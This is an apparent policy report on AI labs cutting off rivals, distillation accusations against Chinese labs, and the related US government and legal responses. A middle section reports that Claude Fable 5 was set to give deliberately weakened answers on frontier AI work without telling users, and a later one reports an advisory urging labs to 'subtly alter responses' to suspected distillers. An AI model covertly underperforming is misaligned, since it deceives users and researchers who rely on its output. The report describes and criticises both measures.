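A month later, Anthropic excluded customers based on who owned them. It already refused to sell in China, but Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese companies kept gaining access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The new rule covers any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, according to the Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). A Singapore software firm that is 60% owned by a Chinese company, for example, loses access wherever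 it does business.

The rule took effect immediately and could apply to ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*. It applied to a class of companies, so no single company was accused of misconduct. Anthropic argued that the law in places like China can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a foreign address does not free them from that pressure. Because this argument concerns what an owner could be forced to do, a subsidiary lost access even if it had used Claude only for routine work such as translating invoices.

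The ban could affect Anthropic revenue in the hundreds of millions, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). That counts against the suspicion that Anthropic was only protecting its market, because a company with that aim would have barred only the Chinese labs. On the other hand, the three companies that OODA Loop names all develop AI models, so the ban hit competitors as well.

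It did not keep determined users out. Five months later Anthropic reported finding the fraudulent accounts that it linked to Chinese labs.

### xAI

In January 2026 xAI's programmers found that Claude had stopped responding inside Cursor. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*, the journalist Kylie Robison reported that they had been using it there to speed up their own development work. Tony Wu, an xAI founder, wrote to staff that many of them had probably noticed already, which suggests that Anthropic gave no warning. Cursor had told xAI that the cutoff was "a new policy Anthropic is enforcing for all its major competitors".

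If Cursor described the policy correctly, it went further than Anthropic's published terms. The terms forbid customers from using Claude for certain purposes, such as building a competing product, while this policy would bar competitors from using Claude at all. But the description reached the public third-hand, from Cursor through Wu's memo to Robison.

The case also shows how a lab can cut off a rival that isn't its direct customer. xAI's programmers sent requests to Cursor, which passed them to Anthropic and paid for them. Closing Cursor's account would have hurt all of Cursor's users. To block only xAI's staff, Anthropic presumably needed Cursor either to identify them or to do the blocking, and VentureBeat describes Cursor as pivotal in the discovery.

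Wu took it fairly well. "We will get a hit on productivity," Wu wrote in the memo, but the loss "rly pushes us to develop our own coding product / models" (quoted in Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*). The Information, a technology news site, later reported that xAI had trained its coding models on Claude's outputs for months, and that after January its engineers carried on through personal accounts and a reseller called Blackbox AI (summarised in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*). If the report is right, xAI had also broken the training ban, and the cut-off slowed the practice but didn't end it.

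### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX, the parent of the AI lab xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August. By then Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI division, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*.

On August 28 OpenAI told SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, that it would stop supplying Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* praises Cursor's team and does not accuse Cursor of wrongdoing. OpenAI objected to SpaceX instead, saying it could not be confident that the company would respect its terms, "based on our experience with Elon Musk's companies violating contracts". It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated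 OpenAI's terms. It added that xAI's own terms were similar.

OpenAI was therefore acting on a prediction, and the contract gave it a reason to act early. Its custom agreement with Cursor let it cancel only within a limited time after a change of owner, so it would have lost that option by waiting to see how SpaceX behaved. It gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days, and set the shutoff for November 12. Cursor could choose an earlier date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. OpenAI also declined to supply its next model, Astra.

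Musk responded publicly that he could not care less, according to The State of AI. Cursor said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of its users' traffic. The market research firm IDC (2026) pointed out that developers could still run supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys.

A few hours after OpenAI's announcement, Tom Brown, a founder of Anthropic, said Anthropic would devote more computing power to Claude inside Cursor, even though a rival's parent company had bought Cursor. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier conduct. In 2025 it had cut off Windsurf over reports that a rival might buy it, and in January it had cut off xAI's staff as competitors. One difference is that Anthropic had by then agreed to buy computing power from SpaceX, which could end the deal at short notice. IDC describes an alliance between Anthropic and SpaceX shaped by computing,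 distribution and competitive interests. Nobody has shown that the deal was why Anthropic expanded Cursor's supply, but a fixed policy of refusing major competitors would have required Anthropic to cut Cursor off.

OpenAI had its own commercial reasons for the withdrawal. IDC notes that it strengthens Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, by removing a leading alternative way to use OpenAI's models. Companies can withhold other products from rivals in the same way, as Meta did when it excluded rival chatbots from WhatsApp.

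### Weaker answers in place of a closed account

A lab can also keep a customer but give it worse service. Anthropic tried this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a model with extra safeguards because of its skill at hacking. The system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety, disclosed that Fable would give deliberately weakened help with "requests targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Examples included the software that runs a large training job and the design of AI chips. Users would still get a reply, but they would not know this was happening. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

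*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's two reasons for the limit. The first was that recent models had become able to speed up their own development. The second was that, since the terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, a technical limit "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". A limit based on what the user asks for also works when the lab doesn't know who is behind an account. Closing accounts requires that knowledge, which is difficult to get when a rival buys through resellers.

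The policy also affects people who are not rivals. The research firm SemiAnalysis said Fable was degrading its work on running models efficiently, according to The Next Web (2026). Academics worried that researchers testing Fable on the restricted tasks would record low scores without knowing that Anthropic had lowered them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy supported the view that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

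Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected more specifically that Anthropic had exempted itself. It could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening the help that others got, so the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated. If the danger is that models speed up AI research too much, a limit that exempts a leading lab addresses only part of it. Anthropic could answer that having fewer labs racing at full speed is still an improvement, but this assumes that the lab left in front is careful, and its competitors have no reason to take Anthropic's word for that.

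Within two days, Anthropic apologised and said that Fable would openly pass such requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The restriction itself stayed. Hiding it had made it harder to evade, because users who don't know that a request has triggered a filter have no reason to reword it. But they also can't contest a penalty they don't know about or learn a rule from it.

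### How much a cut-off hurts

A lab can cut off a rival quickly and without going to court. Windsurf got a few days' notice, and xAI apparently got none. The direct cost to the lab is the lost revenue, which is probably small when the customer is a single rival using the model for its own work.

The rival may not lose much either. It loses only the advantage of the seller's model over the next best one, and only for the staff who actually stop using it. Write $v_1$ for the value of the seller's model to the rival, $v_2$ for the value of the best substitute, and $q$ for the share of use that continues by other routes. The loss is then

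$$(1-q)(v_1 - v_2).$$

Suppose a team of programmers finishes 130 tasks a month with Claude, 125 with the next best model and 100 with no model at all. If the team loses Claude, it can switch to the next best model and finish 5 fewer tasks a month rather than 30 fewer. If half of the programmers keep using Claude through personal accounts, the loss falls to 2.5 tasks. The sanction therefore hurts less as other labs catch up with the seller. Cursor's figure of 5% suggests that it could easily replace OpenAI's models, although a customer in that position would want to play down the loss.

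Cutting off a rival also doesn't undo what it has already gained. If xAI trained its coding models on Claude's answers for months, those models retained that training after January. A rival that loses a supplier also has more reason to become independent of it, as Wu acknowledged in the memo. IDC expects OpenAI's withdrawal to give SpaceX a stronger incentive to combine Cursor with Grok and compete directly for programmers.

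Some ways of getting round these cut-offs were more improper than others. Developers who used their own keys in Windsurf or Cursor were paying the seller, which knew about the arrangement, but the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found broke its rules outright. Cut-offs have a serious weakness as a penalty for rule-breakers, because a company willing to lie about who it is can avoid some of the effect, while a company that obeys feels all of it.

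### Who decides and who else pays

In each case the seller made the decision, and no neutral party reviewed it before it took effect. The quality of the evidence varied. Anyone can check OpenAI's claim that xAI broke its terms, because Musk admitted it in court, but only OpenAI and Anthropic can check what OpenAI's engineers did with Claude Code. Only public anger made Anthropic change its policy on Fable. That worked because Anthropic's system card had disclosed the policy and thousands of paying customers had a reason to care, whereas a single customer with a closed account has much less influence.

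A large customer can negotiate better terms in advance. Cursor's custom contract limited when OpenAI could end it and gave developers about eleven weeks to prepare. The law may offer less help. Constantin notes that the European Union's rules on switching between cloud providers protect only customers who choose to leave, so they don't help one whose provider cuts it off.

Much of the disruption falls on developers who have no part in the dispute. Those who relied on Claude in Windsurf had to find another model or arrange their own access within days. Their employers had broken no rule, and most had no connection with OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged that its decision on Cursor would affect developers most, and promised to support them.

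Cutoffs also have a less visible effect on companies that build products on these models. Windsurf lost access because of an expected sale that never happened. A founder who builds on Claude or GPT might reasonably conclude that selling to one lab could mean losing another's models. That risk would make the company less valuable to labs that might buy it, and would give the supplier some influence over who can buy its customers. Two cases are not enough to show how widespread this is, but both involved coding tools, a market where Anthropic and OpenAI sell their own products.

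### Cut-offs over unsafe conduct

Anthropic's stated reasons were a possible takeover, a competing product, Chinese ownership and, according to Cursor, being a major competitor. OpenAI cited past breaches of contract. None of these decisions was based on a finding that a rival had built or released a model unsafely.

Two of the cases are more closely related to safety than the others. Anthropic based its ownership rule on national security, a concern about what a state might do with Claude, though it applied the rule without looking at any company's conduct. OpenAI mentioned "safety at scale" as one purpose of its custom contracts, and said that more capable models gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers use Astra. But the misconduct it described was about contracts, and it did not say Grok was dangerous or that xAI had skipped any test.

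A lab that wanted to use access to enforce safety would have to tell its customers what it expected of them. It might refuse to sell to any developer of large models that releases one without publishing the results of its safety tests. A rival would then know how to keep its access or win it back, and outsiders could see whether the lab applied the condition evenly. Windsurf's experience suggests that a lab can drop a customer without alleging any breach. Competition law aside, the obstacle to setting such a condition is therefore probably commercial, since the lab would have to turn away well-paying customers that didn't meet it and keep serving competitors that did.

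## Public accusations and appeals to governments

Banning accounts has little effect on a company that was already barred from having them. Anthropic was already refusing to sell to Chinese labs when it found accounts under false names and traced them to three of those labs. It banned the accounts, but others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. A lab in that position can still accuse its rival publicly.

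An accusation doesn't harm the accused until somebody else acts on it, perhaps a customer who switches models or a government that imposes sanctions. American labs have addressed their accusations mainly to the US government. The table gives the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026. An exchange is one request and the model's reply.

| Accused | Accuser and date | Exchanges or prompts | Accounts or users | What they were after |
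|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February 23 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 across all three labs | Reasoning, graded answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Anthropic, February 23 | Over 3.4 million | As above | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February 23 | Over 13 million | As above | Coding and use of tools |
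| Alibaba | Anthropic, letter of June 10 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Software engineering, long tasks that need planning |
| People working for Moonshot, for part of the activity | OpenAI, September 30 | 16,000 in two days | 4,000 in those days, 15,000 by July 28 | Reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers |

### OpenAI and DeepSeek

The earliest accusation concerned DeepSeek's R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek released it in January 2025, before most American companies had publicly matched OpenAI's breakthrough in such models, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. The press soon reported that OpenAI had found evidence of improper copying. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* notes that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also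 spoke publicly about it that month. OpenAI at first raised its own concerns privately, the Taipei Times (2026) reported, so the public heard the accusation long before any of the evidence for it.

In a February 12, 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, which investigates competition with the Chinese state, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to evade its defences. OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. It also said the copying had continued throughout the year since R1's release, and DeepSeek was reportedly preparing another major model, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank.

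OpenAI publicly released its memo describing DeepSeek's methods but kept the account records behind that description. OpenAI's contract sends disputes with customers to arbitration, where the accused can answer and demand proof. OpenAI addressed the memo to a congressional committee, which can't rule on a contract but can hold hearings and write laws without hearing from DeepSeek first.

### Anthropic names three labs

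Eleven days later Anthropic published a much more detailed post, which gave a total for each lab and the types of clue behind each attribution, but not the clues themselves. Anthropic shared technical indicators with "relevant authorities", among others, so officials may have been able to check claims that ordinary readers couldn't. According to Lawfare, Google also reported an attack that month involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

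MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges Anthropic counted. DeepSeek, the best known of the three labs and the first on Anthropic's list, accounted for less than 1%. The number of exchanges is a crude measure, because one long solution to a hard problem may teach a model more than many short replies. Even so, the figures offer little support for the idea that DeepSeek owed its success to Claude.

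In the post, Anthropic also said DeepSeek had asked Claude for "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. This allegation would interest members of Congress, though it had no bearing on a breach of contract.

Anthropic then used the accusation to defend American export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported. Critics of the controls point out that Chinese labs keep improving anyway. Anthropic replied that this progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that distillation on such a scale itself needs advanced chips. By this argument, tighter controls would slow both the labs' own training and their copying.

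The argument may be right, but it makes the controls hard to test. If Chinese labs fall behind, the controls seem to work, and if they catch up, distillation can explain it. A proper test would require knowing how much of a Chinese model's ability came from American models' outputs, and nobody outside the labs has a good estimate. Anthropic was still making the argument in July, when it urged tighter controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

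### A letter about Alibaba

Anthropic made its next accusation in a June 10 letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, before a hearing on AI. It accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, of distilling Claude. Anthropic also told White House officials, and Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

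The letter gave the campaign's size and its dates, April 22 to June 5. Over those 45 days, the operators sent about 640,000 requests a day through 25,000 accounts. That averages about 26 requests per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match. The total is alarming only if the accounts were connected, so the accusation depends on the evidence linking them. Anthropic has kept the underlying records private.

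Anthropic also told the senators that distillation would help China match the abilities of Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. This turned a complaint about fake accounts into a warning about hacking. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out that existing export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation at scale, so Anthropic was in effect asking for new rules.

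The accusation was awkward for Anthropic too, because by making it the company also told investors that a rival could use fake accounts and innocent-looking questions to extract part of its expensive lead. A company that cared only about its market value might have kept quiet, or it might have decided that government protection was worth the embarrassment.

### OpenAI and Moonshot

OpenAI's statement of September 30 described a shorter episode. OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25, it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fit one pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI said it had "fully disrupted" the operation. The operators had found a way to make its models reveal reasoning that OpenAI conceals, without breaking into its systems. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

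OpenAI published these dates and counts and described the technique in general terms, but, as Johnson noted for the news site CyberScoop, it gave no technical basis for linking part of the activity to Moonshot. OpenAI said it withheld more for security reasons. That justifies being vague about the technique, because OpenAI believed that other labs' models had the same flaw. It had told the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which leading labs share safety and security information, about the flaw. But OpenAI could have named the type of evidence that pointed to Moonshot, as Anthropic did in February, without teaching anyone how to repeat the attack.

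Moonshot released Kimi K3, its most impressive model, on July 16, more than a week before the burst of activity that OpenAI described. That activity can't have helped to train K3 as released, though Moonshot could have used the results in a later model.

### From a contract complaint to state policy

By then the US government had made its own accusation about K3, after gradually adopting the labs' complaint over several months. On April 16, the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) presented a report that treated distillation and chip smuggling as parts of one Chinese effort to acquire advanced AI. The following week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act as part of a package on export controls, according to the Select Committee.

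In an April 23 memo, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. Anthropic had written of "industrial-scale campaigns" in February, and American security agencies used the phrase in the title of a warning in September. The government offered to share information with the labs, help them coordinate and develop best practices, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Lawfare's newsletter called this "governmental fist-shaking" that was unlikely to frighten Chinese labs.

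In a contract dispute, the injured party is OpenAI or Anthropic, but in the memo it was "American expertise and innovation". The government had not condemned all distillation. Kratsios praised legitimate distillation and objected to copying that was large-scale, covert and aimed at proprietary technology. This rule is narrower than the labs' contracts, which forbid a rival to distil even openly and on a small scale. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, similarly told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that people largely accept distillation as legitimate when researchers don't use it to compete commercially with the model's owner.

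The White House made a specific accusation about K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot offered at a fraction of American prices. Within 24 hours of its release, K3 led a public ranking of models for building web pages. On July 22 Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, using an internal platform that let it switch between methods of access to avoid detection. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, noted that Kratsios didn't explain how the government knew. An API seller would struggle to see software inside Moonshot, so the description might have come from intelligence work, but readers couldn't tell.

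Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that week that the administration would examine Chinese open models for stolen intellectual property and could impose sanctions within weeks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called K3 "pretty good" and said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had trained it on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. He also declined to say whether the government should ban Chinese models. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called Chinese open models "excellent" and urged the government to let American firms use them. Nvidia has an interest in their use, because companies that run open models need chips.

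### The September advisory

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the most detailed accusation so far, a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. They also criticized DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million because it left out the cost of data collected through distillation.

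For each company, the agencies listed the American models it had copied and, in several cases, the model it had trained with the results. They said, for example, that Moonshot had used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 for K3 and from GPT-4o for the earlier K2. American labs rarely see where their models' answers end up, so the agencies must have relied on sources inside China, inferences by the labs, or both, but they didn't say which.

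Some of the advisory's details don't fit together. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But they date R1 to early 2025, and OpenAI didn't launch GPT-5 until August of that year. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later model, but it can't have used it for the R1 that started the dispute. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so a company could train on its answers without opening an account. These problems don't discredit the whole advisory, but they suggest that the agencies compiled the lists loosely and that any single entry may be unreliable.

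The agencies were more careful about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) stressed that this does not mean the government directed them.

The three agencies also advised American labs to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. Anthropic had apologised in June for a similar measure affecting a broader group, secretly weakening Fable's help with AI research. The Next Web objected that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of knowing it.

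### Measures since the summer

As of mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). American firms need a licence to export controlled goods to companies on that list. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to add the accused labs to the list and to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

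Members of Congress have proposed other measures in the meantime:

- The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese AI models, or software built on them.
- A section of the Senate's defence bill would keep the models of ten Chinese developers out of the Defense Department. It would also cover models that someone else had derived from them, including by distillation.
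- The AI Cyber Defense Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Under the bipartisan bill described in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of models and data. By then, the White House and three security agencies had already accused companies of distillation attacks, although federal guidance had not yet defined the term.

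The Commerce Department issued a binding rule on computing power in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports of chips to overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule could hurt the accused labs badly, and it fits Anthropic's argument that distillers need chips, but it would apply equally to a Chinese lab that had never sent Claude a request.

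The government may be holding back partly because the labs can do more to protect themselves. Zhou reports comments by Sacks suggesting that technical defences could reduce the need for immediate intervention. If that view prevails, the labs will have official support for their accusations but will still have to do most of the enforcement themselves.

### The replies from China

The accused companies have said very little, so the public has no detailed rebuttal of the accusations about any of the campaigns. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to questions about the June letter, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. Moonshot didn't answer CyberScoop before its July article appeared, and none of the six companies in the September advisory responded to requests for comment. Their silence doesn't show that they are guilty, since denying a charge invites further questions.

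Chinese officials have answered in their place. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. The Commerce Ministry had already responded to the threat of sanctions over K3, in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry said that the American claims lacked "any actual evidence" and had no legal backing, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that China would take "all measures necessary" to defend its interests. In September it called distillation a widely used and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet.

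CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the ministry denied Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation is common among companies in both countries. The ministry can argue both points, but the second makes the first less convincing.

The ministry's most specific argument was about timing. It suggested that Chinese models now appear too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. K3 fits this description, since Anthropic released Fable in June and Moonshot released K3 in the middle of July. A few weeks would be far too short to build a model of that size from scratch. But a lab can do most of the training beforehand and add a teacher's answers in the last stage, and judging by Anthropic's count for Alibaba, 45 days is enough to collect tens of millions of them. The short interval makes it less likely that K3 is mainly a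 copy of Fable, but Fable could still have improved it.

The ministry has a stronger case on evidence, because neither the labs nor the government has published the records that would let an outsider confirm an attribution. But the ministry also offered no evidence when it accused American companies of distilling Chinese models, and it did not name the companies. They may not have broken any rule, since many Chinese labs release open-weight models for others to build on.

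### The double-standard objection

The ministry called the American position a double standard, and many Americans agree. The leading labs trained their models largely on text and images gathered from the internet, mostly without asking or paying the people who made them. Media organisations and artists are suing over this. The same labs now object when others gather their models' answers for training. Fortune (2026) responded to Anthropic's February post by asking where wrongdoing ends and standard industry practice begins, and Musk's admission that xAI partly distilled OpenAI's models suggests that the practice is not limited to China.

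In copyright cases, AI labs have generally argued that training on published work is fair use because the model turns it into something new. Distillation, by contrast, uses a model's answers to build another model that does the same job. But illustrators and news publishers object to AI on the same grounds, since it can produce pictures and summaries that compete with their own.

Their second answer is that anyone who opens an API account accepts a contract that forbids training a rival, whereas someone who collects public web pages with a program has usually signed nothing. This difference in consent is real but smaller than it seems, because many websites also publish terms that forbid automated copying, and a distiller who buys from a reseller may have accepted no terms at all.

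Anthropic accuses its rivals of opening tens of thousands of accounts under false names to buy something it had refused to sell them. Such deception is harder to excuse than collecting public web pages, which doesn't normally require a false identity. The accusing labs also argue that copying American models endangers national security, which would matter even if their own record were poor.

DeepSeek may have broken OpenAI's terms even if OpenAI itself trained on novelists' work without permission. The charge of hypocrisy still matters, because a rule becomes a norm only if those who enforce it also accept it for themselves. American labs can't credibly ask others to respect a rule against training on people's work without permission, but they could ask them to respect one against using false identities to get around a seller's refusal. That rule is also closer to what the labs can prove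 from their records.

Even that rule would be awkward for xAI, whose engineers reportedly kept using Claude through a reseller after Anthropic had cut them off. OpenAI responded to xAI's distillation by ending a supply contract with Cursor, but it responded to DeepSeek's by writing to Congress. The difference may reflect prejudice or politics, but there is also a practical explanation. OpenAI can use contracts and courts to punish an American company, but these are much less effective against DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou.

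### Whether the accused stopped

The accusers' own evidence suggests that public blame has done little to stop distillation. OpenAI said DeepSeek continued distilling for a year after the first reports. Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot in February, and the White House later accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, which Anthropic didn't release until June. If the White House is right, Moonshot continued for months after Anthropic's accusation. If not, one of the government's most prominent accusations was unfounded, and people should be more skeptical of later ones.

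Alibaba wasn't one of the three labs on Anthropic's February list, but it could have learned from it. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba's operators then made more requests in six weeks than those three labs had made combined. They started the day before Kratsios issued the memo and continued until June 5. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that the United States can stop a trade that so many resellers and customers sustain.

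The record for MiniMax is less clear. The security agencies date its campaign to late 2025 and describe nothing later. MiniMax may have stopped after Anthropic caught it, or learned to hide better. Accusations might also have discouraged smaller, unnamed companies, an effect that would not appear in published figures.

Technical defences seem to have worked better. According to Zhou, Anthropic reported in October that new measures had cut by 90% to 99% the amount of reasoning distillers could extract. They included limits on editing earlier parts of a conversation, tighter quotas and charges for some malicious requests that returned nothing useful. Anthropic put the false-positive rate of its new detection system below 0.1%. It admitted that the measures cost it revenue and disrupted some legitimate users. It urged other labs and cloud companies to adopt similar defences, since distillers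 would otherwise move to whichever seller protected its models least.

### Whether customers left

American businesses kept using the accused labs' models. On November 20 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published an investigation into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises their finding that both start-ups and very large companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also conceded that no American open-weight model offered what these customers wanted at a competitive price.

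The companies depend on these models for everyday work. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Anysphere, one of the customers that the chairmen criticised, has belonged since August to SpaceX, the parent company of an American lab.

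Three companies are a small sample, and the committees described them as "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The investigation can't show that adoption would have been just as fast without the accusations, which may have led some cautious companies to avoid Chinese models. But there is no sign of a general retreat, and the Commerce Ministry could point to nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked Washington not to cut off their access.

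The accused labs are hard to punish through their customers because many of those customers pay them nothing. IANS reported that Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer. If Airbnb dropped Qwen, it would have to replace a working system, while Alibaba would lose influence and perhaps some future business, but no licence fees from Airbnb. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of its Chinese models, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

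The accusation may even make a model more attractive. To a buyer who wants good answers at a low price and doesn't worry about security or expect legal trouble, the White House's statement that K3 contains some of the abilities of Anthropic's Fable sounds more like a recommendation than a warning.

Chinese developers have begun to ask more of their commercial users, which could give those customers more influence over them. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company that pays Moonshot or Alibaba can threaten to stop paying, and it will probably read an accusation against the developer more carefully if a sanctions order could make the payment illegal.

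Formal sanctions might not stop the labs' progress either. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Z.AI was already on the Entity List when it released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Anthropic warned rivaled Mythos at hacking. The restrictions might have slowed Z.AI, but they did not stop it from releasing models to the public.

Government purchasing rules could put more pressure on customers than any accusation has. The China FIREWALL Act would bar American companies from selling federal agencies products built on Qwen. Zhou expects that even the prospect of such rules may make government suppliers avoid Chinese models. The ban would apply whether or not Alibaba copied Claude, because it would depend on a model's country of origin and not on how its developer trained it.

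## Lawsuits between labs

A lab that sues a rival has to convince a judge, unlike one that makes its accusation in a blog post or a letter to Congress. Elon Musk and his companies have brought three large cases against OpenAI, over engineers who changed jobs, OpenAI's deal with Apple, and OpenAI's founding purpose. In one of them, Musk admitted under oath that xAI had used distillation, though none of the cases is about that practice.

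### Engineers who left xAI

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner keeps confidential. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI in a federal court in California, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to obtain trade secrets, including source code. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI for OpenAI in quick succession that summer, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, Sarah Tishler's analysis for the law firm Beck Reed Riden. xAI alleged that two of them had taken source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers.

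Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint on February 24, 2026, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). xAI had described what its employees did before they changed jobs, but it had not alleged that OpenAI received the files or given facts to suggest that OpenAI had asked for them. Courts in many American states let a former employer argue that someone in a similar new job will inevitably use its secrets. California's courts reject that argument because it would work like a ban on joining a competitor, and the state's policy forbids such bans.

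An early victory in a separate suit against one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, had also weakened xAI's case. xAI had won a temporary order that kept Li out of OpenAI until xAI confirmed the deletion of its confidential information. OpenAI then withdrew Li's job offer. As Beck Reed Riden points out, xAI could no longer argue that OpenAI had used Li's knowledge, because Li never started work there.

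xAI tried again with a narrower complaint about a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting. It said OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted the methods behind Grok 4. On June 15 Lin dismissed this version permanently. Employers routinely ask candidates about past work, Lin reasoned, and a ruling for xAI could make them liable whenever they did so, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Li denies wrongdoing in the separate suit, which was still pending at the time.

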